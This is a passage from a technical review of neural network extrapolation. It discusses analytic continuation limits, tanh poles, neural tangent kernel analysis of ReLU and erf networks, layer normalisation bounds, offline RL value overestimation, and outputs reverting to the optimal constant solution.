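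Outside that interval the multiplying network fails badly. With tanh units, the bias b from above and h = 0.1, it computes [f(u + v) − f(u − v)]/4. For u = 1 and v = 0.5 it returns 0.496, close to the correct 0.5. For u = 100 and v = 50, both terms have reached the plateau of 150 and nearly cancel, so the network returns about 0.01 instead of the correct 5,000.

### Exact values would settle the matter

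Tanh networks are analytic, a stronger property than smoothness, and this seems to overturn the argument. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series at that point. Tanh is analytic on the whole real line, and sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so every tanh network is too. Two functions analytic on the whole line that agree exactly on an interval, however short, agree everywhere. The settlement formula is also analytic, so a tanh network that matched it exactly from year 0 to year 2 would match it forever. No tanh network can equal the alternative with e^(−1/(t−2)), because that function is smooth but not analytic at year 2.

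The theorem is correct, but it does not help here because it requires exact values at infinitely many points, and a dataset has finitely many. *Qualitative neural network approximation over R and C* (2022) notes that some polynomial passes through any finite set of points with different inputs. Polynomials are analytic, so no finite dataset can contradict the assumption that the function is analytic. The theorem also implies that no tanh network can match the settlement formula exactly, because the network would then have to match it at all negative times, where the network has a lower bound and the formula does not.

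Rounding and noise do more damage than the finite number of points. Analytic continuation means extending an analytic function beyond the region where it is known. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proved that, for every ε > 0, knowing an analytic function to within ε on an interval puts no bound on its value at any point outside the interval.

For example, the Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and grows very quickly beyond it. Adding 10⁻⁶ · T₁₂(x) to a function changes it by at most a millionth on that interval but by 3.65 at x = 2. With T₂₀, the change at x = 2 is about 137,000.

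We can continue a function beyond the data if we know a limit on its size. Suppose two candidate functions differ by at most ε on the data, and by at most 1 throughout a surrounding region of the complex plane, where inputs have the form x + iy. Trefethen showed that they differ at any other point of that region by at most ε^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the point. If the data are accurate to d digits, the continuation is accurate to αd digits.

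The shape of the region determines how quickly α falls. It falls gradually from a disc into a larger disc. But along a strip of half-width 1, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten every 1.47 units, so getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π would require starting with 45,000.

### The poles of tanh units

The complex plane matters because tanh is not well behaved there. It has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at ±iπ/2 and at further steps of π along the imaginary axis, a fact that *From Boltzmann Machines to Neural Networks and Back Again* (2020) uses in its own analysis of tanh-like activations. The unit tanh(wx + b) has a pole wherever wx + b equals one of these values. Solving for x puts the nearest poles directly above and below the unit's centre, at a distance of

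π/(2|w|)

from the real axis. A network with one hidden layer is therefore analytic in a strip around the real axis, and the largest input weight limits how wide that strip is certain to be. If that weight is 5, the half-width is 0.31. Trefethen's rate for a strip of this width is a tenfold loss of digits every 0.46 units.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out the case closest to ordinary regression, with inexact readings at equally spaced points between −1 and 1. Their measure of smoothness is the largest ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 inside which the function is analytic and bounded. Let ρ be the sum of its two semi-axes. The ellipse crosses the real axis at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, and up to that point the best possible extrapolation error is, apart from slowly varying factors, proportional to

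ε^α(x), with α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1))/log ρ.

The exponent is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 at the end of the ellipse. Demanet and Townsend constructed a polynomial fit that achieves this error, and proved that no other procedure does better in the worst case.

For a tanh unit with its centre at zero, the ellipse must pass between the two nearest poles, so its short semi-axis is at most π/(2|w|). This gives the following limits:

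| Input weight | Distance of the poles from the real axis | End of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.7 | x = 15.7 |
| 1 | 1.57 | x = 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.52 | x = 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.31 | x = 1.05 |

With a weight of 1, α is 0.64 at x = 1.1, 0.30 at x = 1.4 and 0.03 at x = 1.8. If we ignore constant factors, data accurate to six digits would give nearly four correct digits at 1.1, fewer than two at 1.4 and none at 1.8. Few measured datasets are accurate to more than two or three digits.

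These results also show when extrapolation succeeds. Trefethen gives an example with Chebfun, a program that represents functions by polynomials accurate to about 16 digits. From the values of log(1 + x²) between −1 and 1, Chebfun computes the value at the complex point i/2 to about seven correct digits. Demanet and Townsend add that more readings help if their errors are independent and random, because the fit averages the errors out. If the errors can take any pattern up to size ε, more readings stop helping after a certain number.

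Both papers cover what one can infer about a function known only to be analytic and bounded. Knowing that the target is a small tanh network narrows the possibilities further, but the two parabola networks, with only two units each, show that this may help little.

GELU has no poles, so a GELU network has a Taylor series that converges everywhere. *Physics-informed neural networks for quark Dyson–Schwinger equations and propagator singularities* (2026) uses GELU in a network that must accept complex inputs, because the poles of tanh would have introduced false singularities. Even without poles, extrapolation from inexact data can still be unstable, as the GELU unit that adds 140 at x = 10 shows. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) proves stability for functions without singularities, but only if their growth is limited, and only up to a distance that depends on how small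 the error in the data is.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary networks

Both constructions above are made by hand. A fair objection is that training does not pick at random among all the networks that fit the data. It starts from particular weights and changes them only as needed to fit the data.

The added step gives this reply some support. PyTorch's default limits the starting bias to the same range as the starting weight, −1 to 1 for a single input, so a unit centred at x = 3 starts with a weight of at most 1/3 in size. At x = 1, the input to its tanh is then at most 0.67 in size, far from saturation, so the unit is broad enough to affect the fit inside the range. For the step to have almost no effect there, the weight would have to grow about fifteenfold, and fitting the data does not in itself favour that growth.

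Some theory also supports the reply. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) shows that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples at a time, can limit a network's Lipschitz constant even in regions without data. The result covers inputs where the pattern of active units is a linear combination of the patterns at training inputs, which excludes any input that switches on a unit that was off for every training example. Such a unit is the ReLU counterpart of the added step. A guarantee for all inputs would need at least as many training examples as the product of the layer widths, a number that grows exponentially with depth. The paper gives a milder condition for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

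Training can find very different networks that fit the training range equally well and differ outside it, a condition called underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) studies this by training several networks together on the same data, with a penalty that grows when two networks respond to the same changes in the input. A second penalty keeps the networks sensitive to changes that occur in natural images, so that they cannot reduce the first penalty by differing only on meaningless inputs.

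Three such networks, trained to answer questions about pictures, gave the same answers on most training and validation examples while relying on different parts of the image. Gradient descent can therefore reach these alternatives. Because the penalty pushed the networks apart, the experiment does not show how much ordinary training runs differ. Measuring that requires experiments with random seeds.

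So even if the reply is right, the data still don't determine how the network continues outside the training range. If gradient descent avoids hidden steps, the reason is its starting weights and update rule, and the continuation they produce may or may not match the target.

### What smoothness does provide

Smoothness becomes useful when someone can put numbers on it. Let g be the target and suppose the network f misses it by at most e₀ at the edge of the training range. If L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g, then at a distance d beyond the edge

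|f − g| ≤ e₀ + (L_f + L_g)d.

A second bound uses curvature. If the slopes of f and g differ by at most e₁ at the edge, and their second derivatives never exceed K_f and K_g in size, Taylor's theorem gives

|f − g| ≤ e₀ + e₁d + (K_f + K_g)d²/2.

For a tanh network with one input and one hidden layer, L_f is at most Σ|aⱼwⱼ| and K_f is at most 0.77 Σ|aⱼ|wⱼ², where 0.77 is the largest absolute value of tanh's second derivative. Small weights therefore prevent sudden changes in slope. A ReLU network has no such bound on K_f, because its slope can jump immediately after the last reading. Smooth activations therefore have an advantage, but only for a short distance beyond the data.

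For the settlement curve, smoothness usefully limits the error only for a short time after year 2. From then on, the slope of the true curve is at most 18.4 mm a year and its second derivative at most 9.2 mm per year squared. Suppose a smooth network stays within the same limits and matches the value and slope at year 2 exactly. After half a year, the slope bound allows an error of 18 mm, while the second-derivative bound allows only 2.3 mm. The second-derivative bound allows 9.2 mm after a full year and 589 mm at year 10, which is too loose to be useful.

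Both bounds require a number for the target that we cannot get from the readings. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, obtain one by assuming that the target's derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the range than inside it. They start a Taylor expansion from every point in the range, insert the most extreme derivative seen anywhere in the range, and keep the tightest upper and lower bounds.

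The assumption can fail on an ordinary curve. Between years 0 and 2, the slope of the settlement curve falls from 50 to 18.4 mm a year. Under the first-order version of the assumption, the slope never falls below 18.4, so settlement at year 10 must lie between 210 and 463 mm. The true value is 99.3 mm. The second-order version also fails, because it requires the curve to keep bending downwards at least as sharply as it did at year 2, which gives an upper bound of about −84 mm. The method does better on a target such as a sine wave observed over a full period, where the data include the steepest slopes.

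Engineers who need guarantees state their assumptions about the target function in advance. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) combines ordinary layers of limited spectral norm with splines, which are piecewise polynomials, and derives error bounds that widen with distance from the nearest training input. The bounds hold if the user knows the target's Lipschitz constant. If the user guesses it too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and the paper also tests that case. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) likewise assumes an upper bound on the target's Lipschitz constant, and it controls the network's constant during training. It proves that networks can then extrapolate to arbitrarily large domains if the input features stay in a compact set. With a suitable measure of distance, a finite training set can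 cover all possible inputs.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) argue in *Into the danger zone* that general bounds of this kind are too pessimistic. These bounds take the error inside the training range and add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. If each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 + δ in the test, that distance grows like δ√d, so the bound quickly becomes meaningless. Yet when Adcock and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a standard formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, the error outside the training range kept falling as they added training examples, though more slowly than the error inside.

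Their explanation rests on a strong assumption about the target. It must be analytic in all its inputs together, and a sequence of numbers bᵢ limits how strongly it can depend on input i. A further number ε, which here is not a noise level, measures how far the target extends into the complex plane without trouble. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1 in training and between −ω and ω in the test. For a chosen p between 0 and 1, the main condition is

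(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · Σbᵢ < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

If the bᵢ also decrease quickly enough, the error throughout the larger region falls roughly like m^(1 − 1/p) for m noise-free examples. For example, if p = 1/2 and ε is ten times Σbᵢ, ζ can be as large as 2.22, which corresponds to ω = 1.34. Every input can then go about a third beyond its training range, and the error still falls roughly like 1/m. If the later inputs matter less and less, the theorem allows them to go much further.

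Adcock and colleagues prove this for polynomials and for families of tanh networks designed to approximate polynomials. The theorem does not show that gradient descent on an ordinary MLP finds such a network, although the wing experiment suggests that gradient descent sometimes comes close. The theorem is also consistent with the hidden step, because its guarantee covers only fits chosen from the designed family and targets that meet the condition. To rely on the guarantee, a user has to know how quickly the target's dependence on its inputs decays, which data from inside the range cannot prove.

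## Third view: gradient descent selects the continuation

According to the third view, gradient descent determines how a network behaves outside the training range by selecting one of the many networks that fit the data. For very wide networks, a formula describes this selection.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

Suppose the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights θ change continuously with time, and take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors. By the chain rule, the output at any input x, inside or outside the training range, then changes at the rate

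df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σₖ ∂f(x)/∂θₖ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₖ.

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Θ(x, x′) is large when changing the weights to raise the output at x′ also raises the output at x. The error at each training input xᵢ therefore changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ), and the data have no other influence on the output far from the training inputs.

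In an ordinary network Θ changes during training. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on an earlier result that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width, given suitable random starting weights and a small learning rate. The equation above then has an exact solution. Let f₀ be the network before training, X the n training inputs, y their targets and K the n × n matrix of values Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ). The errors r = f(X) − y obey dr/dt = −Kr, so they shrink to zero as e^(−Kt)r(0) if K is invertible. Integrating the rate of change at x gives

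f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The starting outputs average to zero over random starts, so the average trained network is

f̄(x) = Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ y = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹y.

The coefficients cᵢ depend only on the training data, and x enters only through the kernel. Therefore, f̄ cannot grow faster than the kernel far from the data. Among weight settings that fit the data in this limit, gradient descent reaches the one closest to the starting weights.

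### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

For a network with one hidden layer of m units, the kernel is easy to compute. Write x̂ for the input with an extra entry of 1, which supplies the bias, and let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x̂),

where all weights start as independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Differentiating with respect to the output weights gives the first term below, and differentiating with respect to the hidden weights gives the second:

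Θ(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x̂) σ(w·x̂′)] + (x̂·x̂′) · E[σ′(w·x̂) σ′(w·x̂′)].

Here E is the average over the starting weights w. For ReLU both averages have a closed form, and the sum is

Θ(x, x′) = ‖x̂‖ ‖x̂′‖ g(φ), with g(φ) = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / 2π,

where φ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′. As x moves outwards in a fixed direction, φ approaches a fixed value and ‖x̂‖ grows in proportion to the distance. The kernel approaches a straight line, so the average network does too.

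Xu and colleagues proved a version of this, with a rate of convergence, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained with squared loss in the infinite-width limit. As an input tv moves out along a direction v, the slope of the output along v approaches a constant β_v, and it comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. The architecture alone guarantees only that a finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along v, after its last corner. An infinitely wide network has corners at every distance, but the theorem shows that the distant ones barely change its slope.

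The theorem contains unknown constants, so Xu and colleagues also measured how soon the predictions of real networks become straight. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range and always obtained an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.99. This test is not very strict, since a straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 2 also reaches 0.993, but their plots also show the predictions becoming straight almost immediately outside the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which has corners but is straight along every ray from the origin.

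### When a linear target is recovered

A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear, because its final straight line may have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution's support contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin. A box around the origin satisfies this condition.

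A lemma behind the theorem needs only 2d examples for d inputs: d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. For a network without biases, the formula for g shows why. Replacing x′ by −x′ changes the angle from φ to π − φ, and g(φ) − g(π − φ) = cos φ, so

Θ(x, x′) − Θ(x, −x′) = x·x′.

A linear target has opposite values at x′ and −x′, so the two examples receive opposite coefficients. The curved parts of their contributions cancel, leaving a linear function.

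Biases make the cancellation inexact, because the negative of x̂ = (x, 1) is (−x, −1), which never occurs as an input. Suppose there is one input and the data are two points on the line y = x, at x = −1 and x = 1. The average wide ReLU network passes through both points but ends with a slope of 0.59 instead of 1. With the points at −10 and 10, where the bias matters less, the final slope is 0.96.

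In their experiments, Xu and colleagues found small errors on linear targets when the training inputs covered all directions, and much larger errors when some inputs took only values of one sign or one input never changed. Ordinary linear regression needs less coverage, since it recovers a linear function from any noise-free data whose inputs span the space. Xu and colleagues connect the network's need for coverage with spurious correlations. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, the training data contain no camels on grass, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in that direction.

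Wu and colleagues extended the linear result to deeper ReLU networks. They also studied networks that multiply the outputs of N layers together, unit by unit. The kernel of such a network contains a product of N factors, and far from the data the network follows a polynomial of degree at most N instead of a line. Both kinds of network are trained the same way, so the difference in how they continue comes from the kernel.

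### Data far from the origin

These results describe inputs that move away from the origin, and the kernel depends on where the origin is. Shifting all the inputs together changes the ReLU kernel, although rotating them does not. If an engineer records time as 2000 to 2002 instead of 0 to 2, a network trained on the unscaled numbers has a different kernel and may continue differently outside the training range.

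Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, moves the whole training set infinitely far away in one direction and concludes that the prediction of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is then quadratic near the origin. This is compatible with the result of Xu and colleagues, who keep the data in place and move the test input away.

With one input and a single training point far out on the left, the kernel above gives a prediction proportional to

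1 − πx + 2x·arctan x = 1 − πx + 2x² − (2/3)x⁴ + …

The curve is approximately quadratic near zero. According to Kim's theorem, all derivatives beyond the second vanish, but in this example the fourth does not. The curve bends near zero because, with these starting weights, the corners of the ReLU units are densest there.

### A smooth, saturating network

For a smooth case, take σ = erf, the error function, which saturates at −1 and 1 as tanh does and whose averages over normal weights have closed forms. Its derivative is (2/√π)e^(−z²), and the average of a product of two such bell curves follows from the standard Gaussian integral:

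E[σ′(w·x̂) σ′(w·x̂′)] = (4/π)/√D, with D = (1 + 2‖x̂‖²)(1 + 2‖x̂′‖²) − 4(x̂·x̂′)².

The kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[2(x̂·x̂′)/√((1 + 2‖x̂‖²)(1 + 2‖x̂′‖²))] + (4/π)(x̂·x̂′)/√D.

The first term never exceeds 1 in size, because erf never does. In the second term the numerator grows with x, but so does the denominator. Multiplying out D gives

D = 1 + 2‖x̂‖² + 2‖x̂′‖² + 4[‖x̂‖²‖x̂′‖² − (x̂·x̂′)²].

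The square bracket is never negative, so √D is at least √2·‖x̂‖. Since |x̂·x̂′| is at most ‖x̂‖‖x̂′‖,

|Θ(x, x′)| ≤ 1 + (4/π)‖x̂′‖/√2 ≈ 1 + 0.90‖x̂′‖ for every x.

For a fixed training input x′, the kernel stays bounded however far x moves away. The average prediction is a sum of n such kernels with fixed coefficients, so it stays bounded too. Smoothness does not explain this, because a GELU network is just as smooth and its kernel grows in proportion to the distance, as a ReLU network's does.

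The two points on the line y = x illustrate the difference. These are the average predictions of infinitely wide networks, computed from the formulas above. All three networks fit both points exactly.

| x | Target | ReLU | erf, starting hidden weights of size 1 | erf, starting hidden weights of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.43 | 1.33 | 5.90 |
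| 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 1.33 | 7.26 |

"Size" here means the standard deviation of the hidden weights and biases before training. Reducing it by a factor of ten raises the plateau from 1.33 to about 7.3 without changing the data, the activation or the quality of the fit. Out of many continuations, gradient descent selects one close to where it started, and the starting weights contain no information about the target.

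The formula for a single network adds a random part, f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X), to these averages. This part is zero at the training points and differs from run to run elsewhere. Its typical size stays bounded as x grows for the erf network, but can grow in proportion to the distance for the ReLU network.

### One layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation, separately for each input. If all the values become ten times larger, the normalised values stay the same. Ziomek and colleagues examined how this affects the kernel.

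Their first theorem concerns fully connected networks without it. An activation is positively homogeneous of degree p if σ(λz) = λᵖσ(z) for every λ > 0, which holds for ReLU with p = 1. For any such activation with p > 0.5, some finite dataset makes the average output of the infinitely wide network unbounded. After L layers the kernel grows like the distance to the power p^L, so a ReLU network's kernel grows linearly at any depth. The proof chooses training inputs that all have positive inner products with one another, so the growing parts of the kernels cannot cancel in every direction.

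With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) stays below some constant C for all inputs. The ReLU network with one hidden layer shows how. If the normalisation comes just before the ReLU, the factors ‖x̂‖ and ‖x̂′‖ drop out and the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = g(φ).

It depends only on the angle, and C = g(0) = 1. With the same two training points, the average prediction is 1.04 at x = 2 and 0.91 at x = 10, and it approaches 0.84 as x grows.

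A bound on the output follows in three steps. A kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, so |Θ(x, xᵢ)| ≤ √(Θ(x, x)Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ C. The vector Θ(x, X) has n such entries, and its length is at most √n·C. The length of y is at most √n·max|y|. Multiplying a vector by K⁻¹ stretches it by at most 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Together these give

|f̄(x)| ≤ n · C · max|y| / λ_min for every x.

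Ziomek and colleagues print a different bound, n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min), which cannot be right. The prediction is linear in y, so recording the targets in millimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 1,000, but the printed bound rises only by a factor of about 32. A single training example with target 4 gives a counterexample. If the network starts with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, Θ(x, x) equals C at every input, so λ_min = C and the printed bound is √4 = 2, but the trained network outputs 4 at that example. The error comes from the proof, which takes one square root too many in each of its three steps. The conclusion that the output is bounded still holds.

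A slightly different argument gives a tighter bound. The average prediction is also the inner product of two vectors in feature space, one of length at most √C and the other of length √(yᵀK⁻¹y), so

|f̄(x)| ≤ √(nC/λ_min) · max|y|.

For the two training points, λ_min is 0.84. The first bound is then 2.4 and the second is 1.5, while the prediction never exceeds about 1.05. On larger datasets, both bounds can be far too loose to be useful, because λ_min becomes tiny when two training inputs are nearly identical.

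Appendix C of the paper extends the result to smooth activations. GELU and SiLU are not homogeneous near zero, but they approach ReLU at large inputs, and the appendix shows that this is enough for one layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network to bound the average output. Tanh and sigmoid have degree 0 at large inputs, below the required 0.5, so the appendix covers them only when the network begins with a linear layer followed directly by layer normalisation. The result matters less for tanh networks, since the erf calculation shows that an average output can stay bounded without any normalisation, even though Θ(x, x) grows for erf.

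### Tests on real data

Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, using five random seeds. The networks without layer normalisation continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off quickly. The position of the layer normalisation made little difference.

They then used a public dataset of 45,730 protein structures. The networks had to predict a measure of structural difference, the root-mean-square deviation of atomic distances, from nine physical and chemical properties. The training set was a random 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. The other 10% tested the networks inside the training range, and all larger proteins tested them outside it. The comparison included XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The results are averages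 over ten seeds:

| Model | R² inside the range | R² outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first hidden layer only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second hidden layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models were almost equally good inside the range, so a better fit does not explain the gap outside it. The networks without layer normalisation also made more extreme predictions for large proteins, which is consistent with the theory. XGBoost complicates the explanation because it did worst even though its output is bounded. Its usual trees predict constants beyond the data.

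In a second test, networks estimated age from photographs of faces. The training photographs had one of four ethnicity labels, and the test photographs were labelled "Others". Layer normalisation helped here too. This is weaker evidence about behaviour far from the training data, because a face with a new label need not be measurably far from the training photographs.

All of these networks used ReLU, so the results for GELU and SiLU remain theoretical.

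### Where the guarantee stops

A bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. In the two-point example, the target at x = 10 is 10, but the normalised network predicts 0.91 and the plain ReLU network predicts 6.43. Ziomek and colleagues also note that on some datasets one wants the network to continue a linear trend.

The bound also depends on how the weights were found. For any fixed weights, the output of a network with layer normalisation has an upper limit, because the normalised values have a fixed total size. But Ziomek and colleagues prove that no single limit holds for all weights that minimise the training loss. Their construction adds a layer that carries the signals z, their negatives −z and two very large constants of opposite sign. The constants dominate the standard deviation, so the normalisation divides by nearly the same number for every training input. The next layer multiplies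 by that number, so the normalisation has almost no effect within the training range. It takes effect only when z becomes as large as the constants, which can be arbitrarily large. Reducing h in the parabola network postponed its plateau in the same way. The guarantee must therefore come from gradient descent and its starting weights.

Real networks have finite width, which matters more the further an input is from the training range. At any distance, an infinitely wide erf network still has units whose weights are too small for them to have saturated, and these units contribute more than half of the kernel's limit in the two-point example. In a finite network, all the units eventually saturate as the distance grows, and the output settles on a plateau that the kernel formula does not describe. Ziomek and colleagues cover distant inputs by letting the required width grow with the size of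 the input.

A finite network's kernel also changes during training, as its units adapt to the data. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a formula by Domingos that allows for this. With Θₜ for the kernel at time t and the loss used above, it reads

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) · (fₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt.

This holds at any width for differentiable networks trained with infinitely small steps, and Guo and colleagues extend it to the average output under common training methods with finite steps. The prediction is still a sum over the training examples, but evaluating that sum requires knowing the whole course of training. The sum can therefore explain a continuation after training but can't be used to forecast it.

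They point out that the best trained networks outperform fixed kernels by a wide margin, which suggests that the changes in the kernel are important. Their results also show that the training method affects which continuation is selected. Momentum gives earlier gradients a lasting influence, and Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's steps. Two methods can therefore fit the same data but continue differently outside it. Ziomek and colleagues cite a study of networks that model the forces between atoms, in which the choice of optimiser affected extrapolation.

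### Value networks in offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. In the offline version it learns from a fixed record and cannot try anything new. A value network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in situation s, and its training target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′,

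where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum includes actions that never occur in the record, for which Q is an extrapolation. If the network overestimates one of them, the error enters the next round of targets. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) described this problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) used layer normalisation against it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*.

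The kernel formula shows the limits of that remedy. Suppose there is one situation, every action earns 1 and γ is 0.95, so the true value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The record contains the actions −1, 0 and 1, but the program may choose any action from −2 to 2. In each round, a very wide network fits the same target y at all three recorded actions. Its largest prediction over the allowed actions is sy, where s is the same in every round, so the next target is 1 + 0.95sy.

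For the average ReLU network with one hidden layer, s is 1.126, reached at the unrecorded actions −2 and 2. With γ = 0.95, γs is 1.07, so the targets grow by at least 7% a round without limit. Layer normalisation before the ReLU reduces s to 1.018, and the largest prediction then lies between recorded actions. The targets settle at about 30, which is 50% above the true value. But if γ is 0.99, γs is 1.008, and the normalised network's targets also grow without limit. The bound on its output doesn't prevent this, because the bound is proportional to max|y|, and the targets y here grow with the network's own predictions.

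## Fourth view: networks with many inputs fall back on the average answer

The settlement networks had one input, but a network that classifies colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of networks with many inputs tend to move towards a constant as images or texts become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the output that minimises the training loss when the network ignores its input.

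### Computing the optimal constant solution

For N training labels yᵢ and a loss ℓ, the optimal constant solution is the value c that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

With squared loss, the best constant output is the average label, which we find by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. If a network estimates ages and the training labels are 20, 30 and 70, the best constant is 40, with an average loss of about 467. The middle label, 30, would give about 567.

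A classifier usually turns its outputs f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula, pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Its loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If a share qₖ of the labels belongs to class k, a constant prediction has an average loss of −Σ qₖ log pₖ, which is smallest when pₖ = qₖ for every class. Suppose the training set has 70 cats, 20 dogs and 10 birds. The constant prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an average loss of 0.80, compared with 1.10 for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and 1.40 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

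Kang and colleagues also used the loss log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ² for networks that predict a mean μ and a variance σ². Its optimal constant solution is the mean and variance of the labels, which are 40 and 467 for the three ages.

### The experiments

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The image networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Some test inputs were altered artificially by adding noise or blur. Others differed naturally from the training data, and these included sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs and skin images from patients in other countries.

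To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set, then averaged the probability the classifier gave that each test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets look alike, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution under all three losses. Networks that predicted a variance gave larger variances for less familiar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

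The score is a rough measure because it stops rising once the classifier separates the two sets, even if the inputs become stranger. Kang and colleagues also point out that a subset of the training data with one unusual feature can score high even though the network handles it well. The evidence for transformers is weaker still, because for the Amazon test they kept only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection alone may have moved the outputs towards the constant.

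### How the signal fades

A layer multiplies its incoming representation φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Trained weight matrices amplify a few directions much more than the rest, and the representations of training inputs lie largely along those directions. Kang and colleagues found that the representations of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions. The product Wφ is therefore smaller, and this reduction accumulates in the later layers. The biases don't depend on the input, so they increasingly determine the output.

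In the example with cats, dogs and birds, suppose the output biases are log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, so that an input with no signal gets the class shares. A familiar picture of a dog adds 6 to the dog output, which raises the probability of "dog" from 20% to 99%. If an unfamiliar picture of a dog keeps only 60% of the normal signal at each of five layers, 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the signal remains. This adds 0.47 to the dog output, which raises the probability from 20% to only 28.5%.

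The biases need not match the optimal constant solution. A network with an output bias β can be written as f(x) = β + s(x), where s(x) is the signal that depends on the input. With squared loss, the derivative with respect to β is zero at the minimum of the training loss, so the average prediction on the training data equals the average label. But β itself equals the average label only if the signals s(xᵢ) average to zero. Kang and colleagues therefore tested the match directly by setting the representation at a late layer to zero, and found that the remaining output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They measured the shrinking on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On the first two it appeared with and without normalisation layers.

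Two exceptions to the general rule still support the mechanism. When Kang and colleagues altered digits specifically to cause misclassification, the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened with an age predictor when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels, to photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the outputs towards the constant, as expected. In both exceptions the representations grew. The age estimates rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. The size of the representation therefore predicted the network's behaviour better than the unfamiliarity score did.

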